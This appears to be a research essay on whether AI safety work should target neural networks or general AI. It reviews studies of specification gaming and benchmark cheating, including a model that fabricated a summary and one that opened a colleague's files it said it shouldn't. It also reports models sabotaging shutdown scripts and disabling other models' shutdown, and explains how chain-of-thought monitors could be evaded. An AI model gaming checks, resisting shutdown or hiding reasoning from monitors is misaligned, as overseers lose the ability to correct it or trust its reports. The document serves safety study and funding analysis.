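Transformers date from 2017 and modern deep learning from about 2010, so in 2026 they are about 9 and 16 years old. The chance of an equally revolutionary idea within five years is then 5/14, or about 36%, for transformers and 5/21, or about 24%, for deep learning. For neural networks as a whole, which go back about 70 years, it is about 7%. The estimate depends heavily on whether "the current paradigm" means transformers, deep learning or neural networks.

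Daniel Filan suggested a similar calculation in his interview with Samuel Albanie about DeepMind's safety plan. If the paradigm could have failed in any of 12 years and didn't, the chance that it fails in a given year is roughly 1 in 12, or about 35% over five years.

These formulas use only age, so they leave out what we know about the rivals. They also don't distinguish between replacing a paradigm and building on it. The transformer was revolutionary, but it was a new kind of deep learning. The next advance that large may also be a kind of deep learning, so 24% is probably too high for the chance that developers abandon deep learning within five years.

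Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning, because the brain is a neural network. This is a reason to think that some neural network can achieve general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the first AGI will use one.

He also thinks that companies won't risk a new paradigm while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying out the proposals they already had, and then continue from where language models left off. If he is right, safety researchers who plan to study deep learning now and switch later would have very little time to learn about its replacement, because the evidence would favour deep learning until shortly before the change.

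### If AI does the research

AI systems that can do AI research could further shorten the wait for a new paradigm. Alexander treats his Lindy estimates as an upper limit on that wait, partly because he expects AI to start contributing to the research. If AI made research three times faster, five years would bring as much progress as 15 did before, and the chance of an idea as important as deep learning within those five years would rise from 24% to 15/31, or about 48%. The threefold speed-up is only an illustration, but even a modest speed-up would make a large difference.

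Companies could also use a new idea sooner than in the past. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enormous data centres, so they could try a promising new design at full scale almost immediately. DeepMind's assumption of smooth progress gives limited reassurance about this, because it applies only if computation and research effort grow gradually.

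However, the AI systems that did this research would probably rely on deep learning. If an AI has to be dangerously capable before it can invent a new paradigm, the first dangerous systems will be built on deep learning. In that case, it makes sense to study neural networks first, even if they don't stay dominant for long. But finding a new training method might take only narrow technical skill. A fairly harmless research assistant could then help people build a dangerous system of a new kind before any deep-learning system had become a serious threat.

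Forecasts about the first dangerous systems also don't apply to the far more capable ones that might follow. When Filan asked how long the argument for the current paradigm would hold, Albanie said DeepMind would very likely revise its plan before 2030 and wasn't relying on any assumption about what came afterwards. Many supporters of tailored research expect vastly superhuman AI to use methods quite different from today's. They hope that if people align the first systems capable of replacing human researchers, those systems can work out how to align their successors.

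Critics of this plan worry that an AI could produce alignment research that looks good but contains mistakes people can't find. People would have to decide whether to trust its proposal for a system with an unfamiliar design, and what they had learned from neural networks might not help them much.

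## Whether general results have held for neural networks

Some general research is now old enough to check against neural networks. Long before ChatGPT, and often without neural networks in mind, researchers warned that AI systems would exploit loopholes in their objectives and resist shutdown. They also proposed assistants that stay unsure of what their users want. If these ideas fit neural networks poorly, funders have little reason to expect them to work for later kinds of AI.

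But a general claim can be true of neural networks without being very useful. For example, "AI systems will sometimes surprise their designers" was bound to come true. A claim deserves more credit if someone made it in advance and it could have turned out false.

### Specification gaming

A system games its specification when it meets its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. Many early examples come from evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who had evolved programs or simulated creatures. In one, GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. In another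 experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring function then gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

GenProg edits ordinary code, not a neural network. Lehman and colleagues explained the pattern by saying that it is often easier to exploit a loophole in a score than to do what people wanted. This explanation doesn't depend on the system's design. Their stories can't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked for surprising cases and chose the best of 90.

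If the explanation is right, neural networks trained to get high scores should do the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings, including customer service, sales and coding. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Every leading model gamed its specification at least some of the time in most settings.

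The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its specification more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 54%. On average, the increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because developers had used many coding tasks in training.

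Newer models still cheat. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine AI agents difficult assignments and left hints about how to cheat. For example, an agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contained the coordinates. Averaged over ten kinds of assignment, the cheating score ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but didn't reliably stop it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed violations generally became more common with each new release before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though the rates also depend on how many loopholes the tests contain.

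The general claim has therefore held up well, but it doesn't predict how often a particular system will cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% on a different set of tasks and models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 text games, a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. Even two models from the same company can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46% on CheatBench, about four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The general explanation applies equally to both, so finding out why they differ would require studying how Anthropic trained them.

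### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It explains the empty list, but not how far you can optimize a measure before the results get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for reward models, which stand in for human judges during training.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true score. They used its judgements to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and recorded the true score, which rose at first and then fell.

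They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The true score, R, followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The distance d measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original ones, and is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. The constant α reflects how much the true score gains from optimisation, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

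Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a d of 2.5 means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that would tend to give you worse answers with higher proxy scores.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, so larger reward models can withstand more optimisation.

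The researchers found these formulas by trying various ones and keeping those that fitted, rather than deriving them from Goodhart's law. General theory was more useful for explaining the result. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus random noise. A high proxy score then reflects both quality and luck. If the true score and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point to the true score on average. The average true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in the true score.

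Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, which is often right for ordinary answers but not for extremely long ones. They took this category of failure from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects. They also note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found very similar curves in toy environments in 2020, so in this case theorists knew the rough shape of the curve before anyone measured it in language models.

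Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights had almost the same gap between proxy score and true score, although one might expect the larger model to be better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The experiment compared only these two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The experiment also leaves out cases where people themselves approve of the wrong thing.

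*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a formula for its effect, and starts to develop a theory that treats the data and the distance as separate budgets. The pattern has therefore held under a different training method, but all these experiments used neural networks, and nobody has shown that the same formulas hold for anything else.

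### Power-seeking and shutdown

The coffee-fetching robot's reason to avoid shutdown seems to apply to nearly any goal. Critics reply that people are imagining human drives in machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a theorem in which the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the structure of the environment, not from a survival instinct.

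In a simple hypothetical case, a robot reaches a fork in a corridor. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms and stay there forever. A reward function gives each of these four outcomes a number, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward in the long run. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18, or 75%. With 999 rooms, going right would be best in 99.9% of the orders.

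The original theorem guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the orders. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this fraction to three quarters for a very similar example. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a position with one possible future has a power of 1/2, and a position with two has a power of 2/3 because the agent can choose the better one. Avoiding shutdown usually keeps more futures available, so it counts as seeking power.

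The theorem is about optimal policies, which get the highest possible reward, so it doesn't directly describe trained networks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything about its situation. The theorem also gives equal weight to every assignment of rewards, whereas developers try to choose good ones. And as Turner told Paul Christiano, a network doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as its goal.

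The 2022 paper extends the result to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) shows that an agent that learns a goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming that training picks the goal at random from all those consistent with what the agent experienced. Finding out whether gradient descent does anything like that requires studying neural networks rather than developing more theory about ideal agents.

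In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether language models allow shutdown by giving them a set of problems and telling them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, according to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. When the researchers explicitly told the models to allow shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied.

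A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown in order to finish a task. The rate of resistance varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

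It isn't clear how much these results support the general argument. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model had wrongly treated the task as more important than allowing shutdown. When the researchers told it that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. One commenter on the paper thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation, and that the model may well recognise that staying on helps with many goals but not consider this a good enough reason to disobey a clear instruction. Another commenter distinguished between staying on to finish a particular task and seeking to survive in general. The evidence so far fits the narrower tendency, as the coffee example would lead us to expect.

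*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also points out that resistance in some situations today doesn't show that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

Some models also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of getting on well. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, but Song, whose team ran the newer experiments, told Fortune that her prompts had no such language. The power-seeking theorem doesn't obviously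 predict this behaviour, because saving another model doesn't necessarily give the first one more options. One guess is that the models are instead imitating loyalty they have read about.

The informal argument correctly predicted that some systems would resist shutdown, but these experiments don't test the theorem, which is about the share of goals that make resistance worthwhile. A better test would be to train many networks on different reward functions, put them in a new situation where they could avoid shutdown, and count how many did.

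### A theory that produced a working assistant

An assistance game extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. A person and an assistant share a goal, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. The assistant's reward depends on the real goal, not on people's judgements, so it gains nothing by fooling them. Until recently, researchers had solved only very small versions, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

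Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft. The person sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A correct change to a block earns one point and an incorrect change loses one. If the assistant has a probability p of being right about a change, its expected reward for making it is

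p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Looking only at the immediate reward, it should therefore act when it is more than 50% sure and otherwise wait to learn more.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed. Early in training, nearly all of an assistant's guesses are wrong. If one in ten is right, the average reward is −0.8. The assistant therefore learned to do almost nothing, and even the best version built only about 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions was one change that helped a little, but its risk would have been easy to miss without the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person so that it could do the work itself.

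The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which house the person wants and their next actions, and training combines it with a tree search similar to AlphaGo's. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from about 200 to 158. Real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. It also learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

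Simulations based on the common assumption that people choose nearly perfect actions predicted real people's behavior poorly, so the researchers combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. They needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people, but it would be far harder to model accurately how people use a general-purpose assistant.

This is the clearest case of general theory improving a neural network. The theory came first and specified both the reward and what the assistant shouldn't know. But the experiment measured helpfulness, not whether the assistant would let people switch it off. It also lacked a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a single movement or block is hard to judge in isolation.

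Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. They suggest, for example, rewarding a coding assistant for passing tests that the user can't see, so that it has a reason to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed. This would reduce the incentive to fool the user. However, a system can still game hidden tests, and the agents in CheatBench often looked for hidden answers.

### Did older writing get human values wrong?

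MIRI long argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. But GPT-4 learned to answer everyday moral questions quite well, without anyone writing those values down. Some people concluded that MIRI had wrongly predicted that machines wouldn't understand human values.

Matthew Barnett, whose post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* set off much of the debate, explicitly rejects that reading of MIRI. He claims that GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good about as reliably as an average person can. He concludes that it provides a usable specification of human values, and that this was easier to get than MIRI had suggested.

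The two sides were partly talking about different things. MIRI's defenders reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. They also point out that MIRI often used "human values" to mean what people would want after much more thought, which we can't learn from GPT-4's answers to everyday questions.

Phan and colleagues recorded a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to show what it could do, and a checker rejected its first seven attempts. The model then searched for a colleague's designs and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, but it opened the file in the next step. This shows that a model can state the right rule and then break it, though it is one case that the researchers chose to highlight.

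In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour is genuine and that alignment generalises well, but he says this doesn't prove that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align. Many newer agents cheat at high rates, which makes his optimism harder to accept.

Barnett is probably right that a rough specification of human values was easier to get than expected. But a specification that works for answering questions may not work as a target for optimisation. A reward model is a learned specification of what people approve of, and Gao and colleagues found that it stops being a good guide when a system optimises for it too hard. GPT-4's answers don't show that it would avoid this problem.

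Critics also say that if MIRI's theory implies nobody can train an AI to do modest tasks safely, it must be wrong, because people do this every day. Defenders answer that the theory is about systems powerful enough to make plans that people can't check. This answer is consistent, but it means success with today's networks can't refute the theory, so MIRI can't claim today's failures as strong evidence for it either.

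### Guidance or hindsight?

People would have discovered specification gaming without any general theory. Researchers in digital evolution kept running into it, told each other about it at conferences, and fixed each loophole as they found it. Developers of language models often do the same. GenProg's users could not have predicted from Goodhart's law that their tests would accept an empty list.

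General theory did more to guide research on whether AI systems resist shutdown. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves, many years before any language model could sabotage a shutdown script. His argument gave researchers more reason to test for such behaviour in models that seemed harmless.

Assistance games came closest to providing a remedy rather than just a warning, but it took about a decade, a new algorithm and a neural network to make the theory work in Minecraft. A funder who pays for general theory should probably expect to pay for the work of putting it into practice too.

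## Whether safety results survive a change of design

Unlike general theory, research tailored to neural networks can be useful today but stop applying when developers change the design. How much would be lost depends on the size of the change.

Even a small change in design could matter, because most current tools come from work on a single design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers developed many of the main techniques specifically for transformers, although some of the founding work studied networks that recognise images. The review leaves open whether these tools and findings reflect something general about neural networks.

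### From transformers to recurrent networks

When a transformer processes a word, its attention mechanism can use every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called its state, and updates it with each word, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. Two modern examples are RWKV and the state-space model Mamba.

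By 2024, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) could match transformers of the same size. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability tools developed for transformers on these networks. One tool, steering, uses pairs of answers in which one shows a behaviour, such as flattery, and the other doesn't. Researchers average the difference in the network's activations across the pairs. Adding this average to the activations while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. It had very little effect on flattery in either model.

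Another tool, the tuned lens, shows which word the network would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. As with transformers, the predictions got better with each layer.

The last test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on the activations for easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard Bob questions. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On two of the eleven tasks, the probes averaged about 0.5 on both models, so the method's weaknesses mostly carried over too. A related method for detecting when a model had switched to Bob's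 answers did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

These tools transferred because they all read or edit the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Paulo and colleagues didn't test tools that trace a network's calculation step by step, which are more likely to depend on the details of the design.

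Other researchers did look at those steps. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found that most features were similar in transformers and Mamba. They also studied the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by finding the last time a word appeared and copying what came next. Its structure was much the same in Mamba, except that Mamba stores information about each word one position later. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) also found no systematic difference in features, but compared only two very small models.

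Tools that rely on attention don't carry over so easily. Attention scores show how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier word, and Mamba has no such scores to inspect. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's calculations in a form that attention-based tools can use. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through a network to estimate how much each input contributed to an output. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that the method's standard rules caused problems in several parts of Mamba, so researchers had to write new ones. In both cases, the basic idea carried over, but researchers had to redo the mathematics.

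### Tools that miss things without failing

A tool that plainly breaks is less dangerous than one that still gives sensible results but misses something important. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports an example with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a network's activations would affect its later output on average. Researchers use the lens to see which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

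The original lens reads only the residual stream, but a recurrent network can also carry information in its state. Wang and Reid built a version that reads the state and tested both lenses on tasks with known intermediate concepts. A score of 1 meant that a lens always ranked the right concept first. On Mamba-2, the original lens scored 0.46 for arithmetic with several operations, and the new one scored 0.80. For correcting typos, the scores were 0.30 and 0.71. Someone who used the original lens would have seen plausible concepts and had no obvious sign that others were missing.

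Changing the model's reasoning was harder than reading it. Suppose a question describes Brazil without naming it and asks what language is spoken there. If researchers replace "Brazil" with "Mexico" in the activations, the model should answer "Spanish". Wang and Reid found that such edits often made the model output the new concept itself, which here would be "Mexico". A safety method that only needs to detect a bad plan may therefore transfer better than one that must correct it.

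These experiments used fairly small models, mostly with fewer than 3 billion weights, so they don't show how hard the same repairs would be on a leading system.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another AI or a person reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. If a model plans to cheat, the plan often appears in the text, sometimes as openly as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had few other ways to work out what the agents had done, according to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

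Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why monitoring a model's chain of thought works and why it might stop working. In a standard transformer, information passes from earlier to later layers through a fixed number of layers. The model can only send a result from the last layer back to the first by writing it as text and reading it again. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out your working on a hard maths problem. If a plan needs more steps than the layers can do in one pass, some of it has to go through the text.

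A model's architecture doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning it writes. Models usually write readable reasoning because they first learned from human writing, but Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make it drift from ordinary language. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good might also make it less honest. Some harmful actions may need so little reasoning that a model can take them without writing any down.

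The method could stop working entirely if models reasoned in activations, their internal numbers, instead of words. Such a model feeds its activations back into itself, so it can think for longer without writing anything. One version is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each word. A model with 48 layers that loops four times applies 192 layers before each word. Korbak and colleagues say that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

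Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on a narrow assumption about how AI systems are designed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that monitoring can support an argument that a system is safe only if the leading AIs "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning. Developers might have to intervene in training to keep the reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it.

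### What happens when less reasoning is visible

Early evidence suggests that less visible reasoning makes monitoring harder in some cases. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a looped model's written reasoning shows that the model used a user's guess to answer a question. The guess was always correct.

Their score divides how often the reasoning mentions using the guess by how often the guess must have made the difference. Suppose the model gets a question right in one try out of four without the guess and in all four with it. The guess then accounts for at least three of the four correct answers. If the reasoning mentions using the guess in two of those four, the score is 2/3, or about 67%.

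In one test, the researchers told the model to conceal the guess. Raising the number of loops from four to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. But the score stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks, and looped models as a group weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The controlled comparison used a single family of small models, so it justifies testing larger looped models but not assuming that all of them will be opaque.

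*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as a matching ordinary model, despite its different design. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random words and improves the whole block over as many as 48 steps. The researchers measured the longest chain of calculation it could perform between points that people can read. If people can't read anything between steps, the chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary model. But the researchers could reduce what passed between steps to a few likely words for each position without making the model perform worse. If people can read those words, the chain is only 1.1 times as long.

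This was partly luck, because the design happened to push the information between steps towards ordinary words. Engels and colleagues warn that models with other designs or more reinforcement learning might be much harder to read. Researchers would then have to rely on tools that examine a model's internals. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to misbehave, and probes detected misaligned reasoning in its activations even when its output looked fine.

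Monitoring can also weaken without a change of paradigm. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's design may not be the main reason. Kahn reports that Astra uses looping in part of its network, but that OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

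Later research at OpenAI supports part of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models that were better at predicting text could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers used these two abilities as rough proxies for monitorability, which they expect to fall as models improve. So even a funder who is sure that transformers will last shouldn't assume that chain-of-thought monitoring will keep working.

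### Misleading inputs beyond neural networks

Evidence about larger changes is older and much thinner. The best of it comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong but a person still gets them right. Researchers had mostly studied these with neural networks when Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) asked, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, whether an input that fools one kind of system would fool others.

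They trained five kinds of system to recognise handwritten digits. Besides a neural network, they used:

- logistic regression, which adds up the pixels with a different weight for each
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups of examples
- a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about individual pixels
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a new image with stored ones

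Many of the misleading images also fooled systems with other designs. Of those made to fool logistic regression, 91.43% also fooled the support vector machine and 87.42% fooled the decision tree. Depending on which system the researchers had targeted, the tree got between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images wrong. The neural network did much better, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly resistant. However, the lowest rates may be misleading because the researchers couldn't make their attack on the decision tree change images as much as their other attacks did. Its images differed from the originals by only about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for three of the other attacks.

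The researchers also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a logistic regression model to imitate its answers, and made images that fooled the imitation. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of these images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

Vulnerability to attack carried over between designs better than the method for studying it. To attack a neural network, researchers can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. This doesn't work on a decision tree, because changing a pixel's value has no effect until the value crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Papernot and colleagues had to invent new attacks for decision trees and support vector machines.

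Nobody knows exactly why the images transfer. One explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues and described in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), is that the weakness comes from the data. Images contain patterns that help a system classify them but are easy to disturb, and systems with different designs may learn the same ones. If this is right, the finding should hold for many systems that learn from similar data, but not for a planner with hand-written rules. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes, however, that transfer doesn't always happen.

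Among large networks, images designed to make one model give a particular wrong answer often cause errors in another model too, but rarely that same wrong answer. As with Wang and Reid's edits, control is harder to transfer than a more basic effect.

Recognising digits is also very different from pursuing a goal or deceiving a supervisor. These results make it plausible that some failures of neural networks will appear in other learning systems, but they don't show which ones.

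### What rebuilding would cost

Nobody has measured how long it would take to rebuild safety methods for a new kind of AI, so any ranking of those methods is a judgement. That judgement depends mostly on what each method needs from the system.

Safety methods that rely on reading a system's written reasoning would take almost no work to adapt to another system that reasons in readable text. If the new system doesn't, these methods would have no text to work with. Developers would have to translate its internal reasoning, which is a hard interpretability problem, or give up some efficiency to make it write its reasoning down.

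Adapting methods that depend on a network's internals to a new design takes work, but the amount varies a lot. Probes and steering needed few changes for Mamba, while attention-based tools needed new mathematics. Even when a tool runs without changes, researchers have to check whether the new design stores information somewhere else. Most of these tools would be useless outside neural networks, and researchers who wanted to understand an opaque evolved program would have to start again.

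Training methods should be easier to transfer between deep learning systems, as reinforcement learning from human feedback was. Outside deep learning, the basic idea could work with any system that learns from people's judgements. Evolutionary search, for example, could use those judgements to decide which programs to keep. Researchers would still have to repeat their measurements, because nobody knows whether results such as Gao and colleagues' formulas would hold. A system that doesn't learn would need its rules rewritten instead.

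Methods that only observe behaviour are the easiest to transfer to a new design. Researchers could put almost any agent in a situation where it can cheat or resist shutdown, though a robot would need different tests from a chatbot. Researchers can also reuse an experiment's design even when they have to change its tools. Paulo and colleagues reused the existing Alice and Bob questions for Mamba, with only slightly modified code.

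But a system may recognise such tests, and after a sudden change of design, developers might have little else to rely on until they rebuilt their internal tools.

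## How funders have treated tailored research, general research and work that serves both

A funder that pays only for research on neural networks is betting that safety researchers won't have to start again with another kind of AI, or that they will have enough time if they do. Few funders openly say they are making this bet. Open Philanthropy did in 2021, when it invited proposals for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems". Its choices matter more than most because it is by far the biggest funder in the field, according to the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*.

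### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy published the call in October 2021. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years, whether they worked at a university, a company or alone. Open Philanthropy focused on scenarios where developers build advanced AI out of "large neural networks". Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the explanation of the risks, noted that their views might not represent the whole organisation.

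They imagined people training these networks with rewards from human evaluators. They worried about deception, goal misgeneralisation and behaviour too complicated or time-consuming for the evaluators to judge.

Proposals had to fit one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, getting better training signals from human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Only interpretability was about neural networks by definition. An evolved program could also learn from human feedback, and any system that answers questions can be honest or dishonest, so most of the restriction came from the scenario rather than the directions.

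Applicants had two to five pages to explain what they would do, what they hoped to learn, and how that would help. They could answer the last question by showing either that the project addressed the failures above or that it would otherwise make a takeover by power-seeking AI less likely. Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine these answers critically, but the second option did not mention neural networks, so someone reading only the application form might have thought general research had a fair chance.

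In a footnote to its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy also narrowed the call by focusing on methods in which people give feedback throughout training, although it accepted that there might be good approaches that don't use human feedback.

An earlier draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), had a limit of $750,000 and allowed descriptions of up to ten pages. Open Philanthropy changed both limits in the final call but kept the sentence about large neural networks word for word.

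### Carey's question and Bergal's rule

Open Philanthropy had asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, to comment on the draft, though it said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a later call might cover research that applies equally well to deep learning and other systems. He suspected that a lot of useful work of this kind lacked funding.

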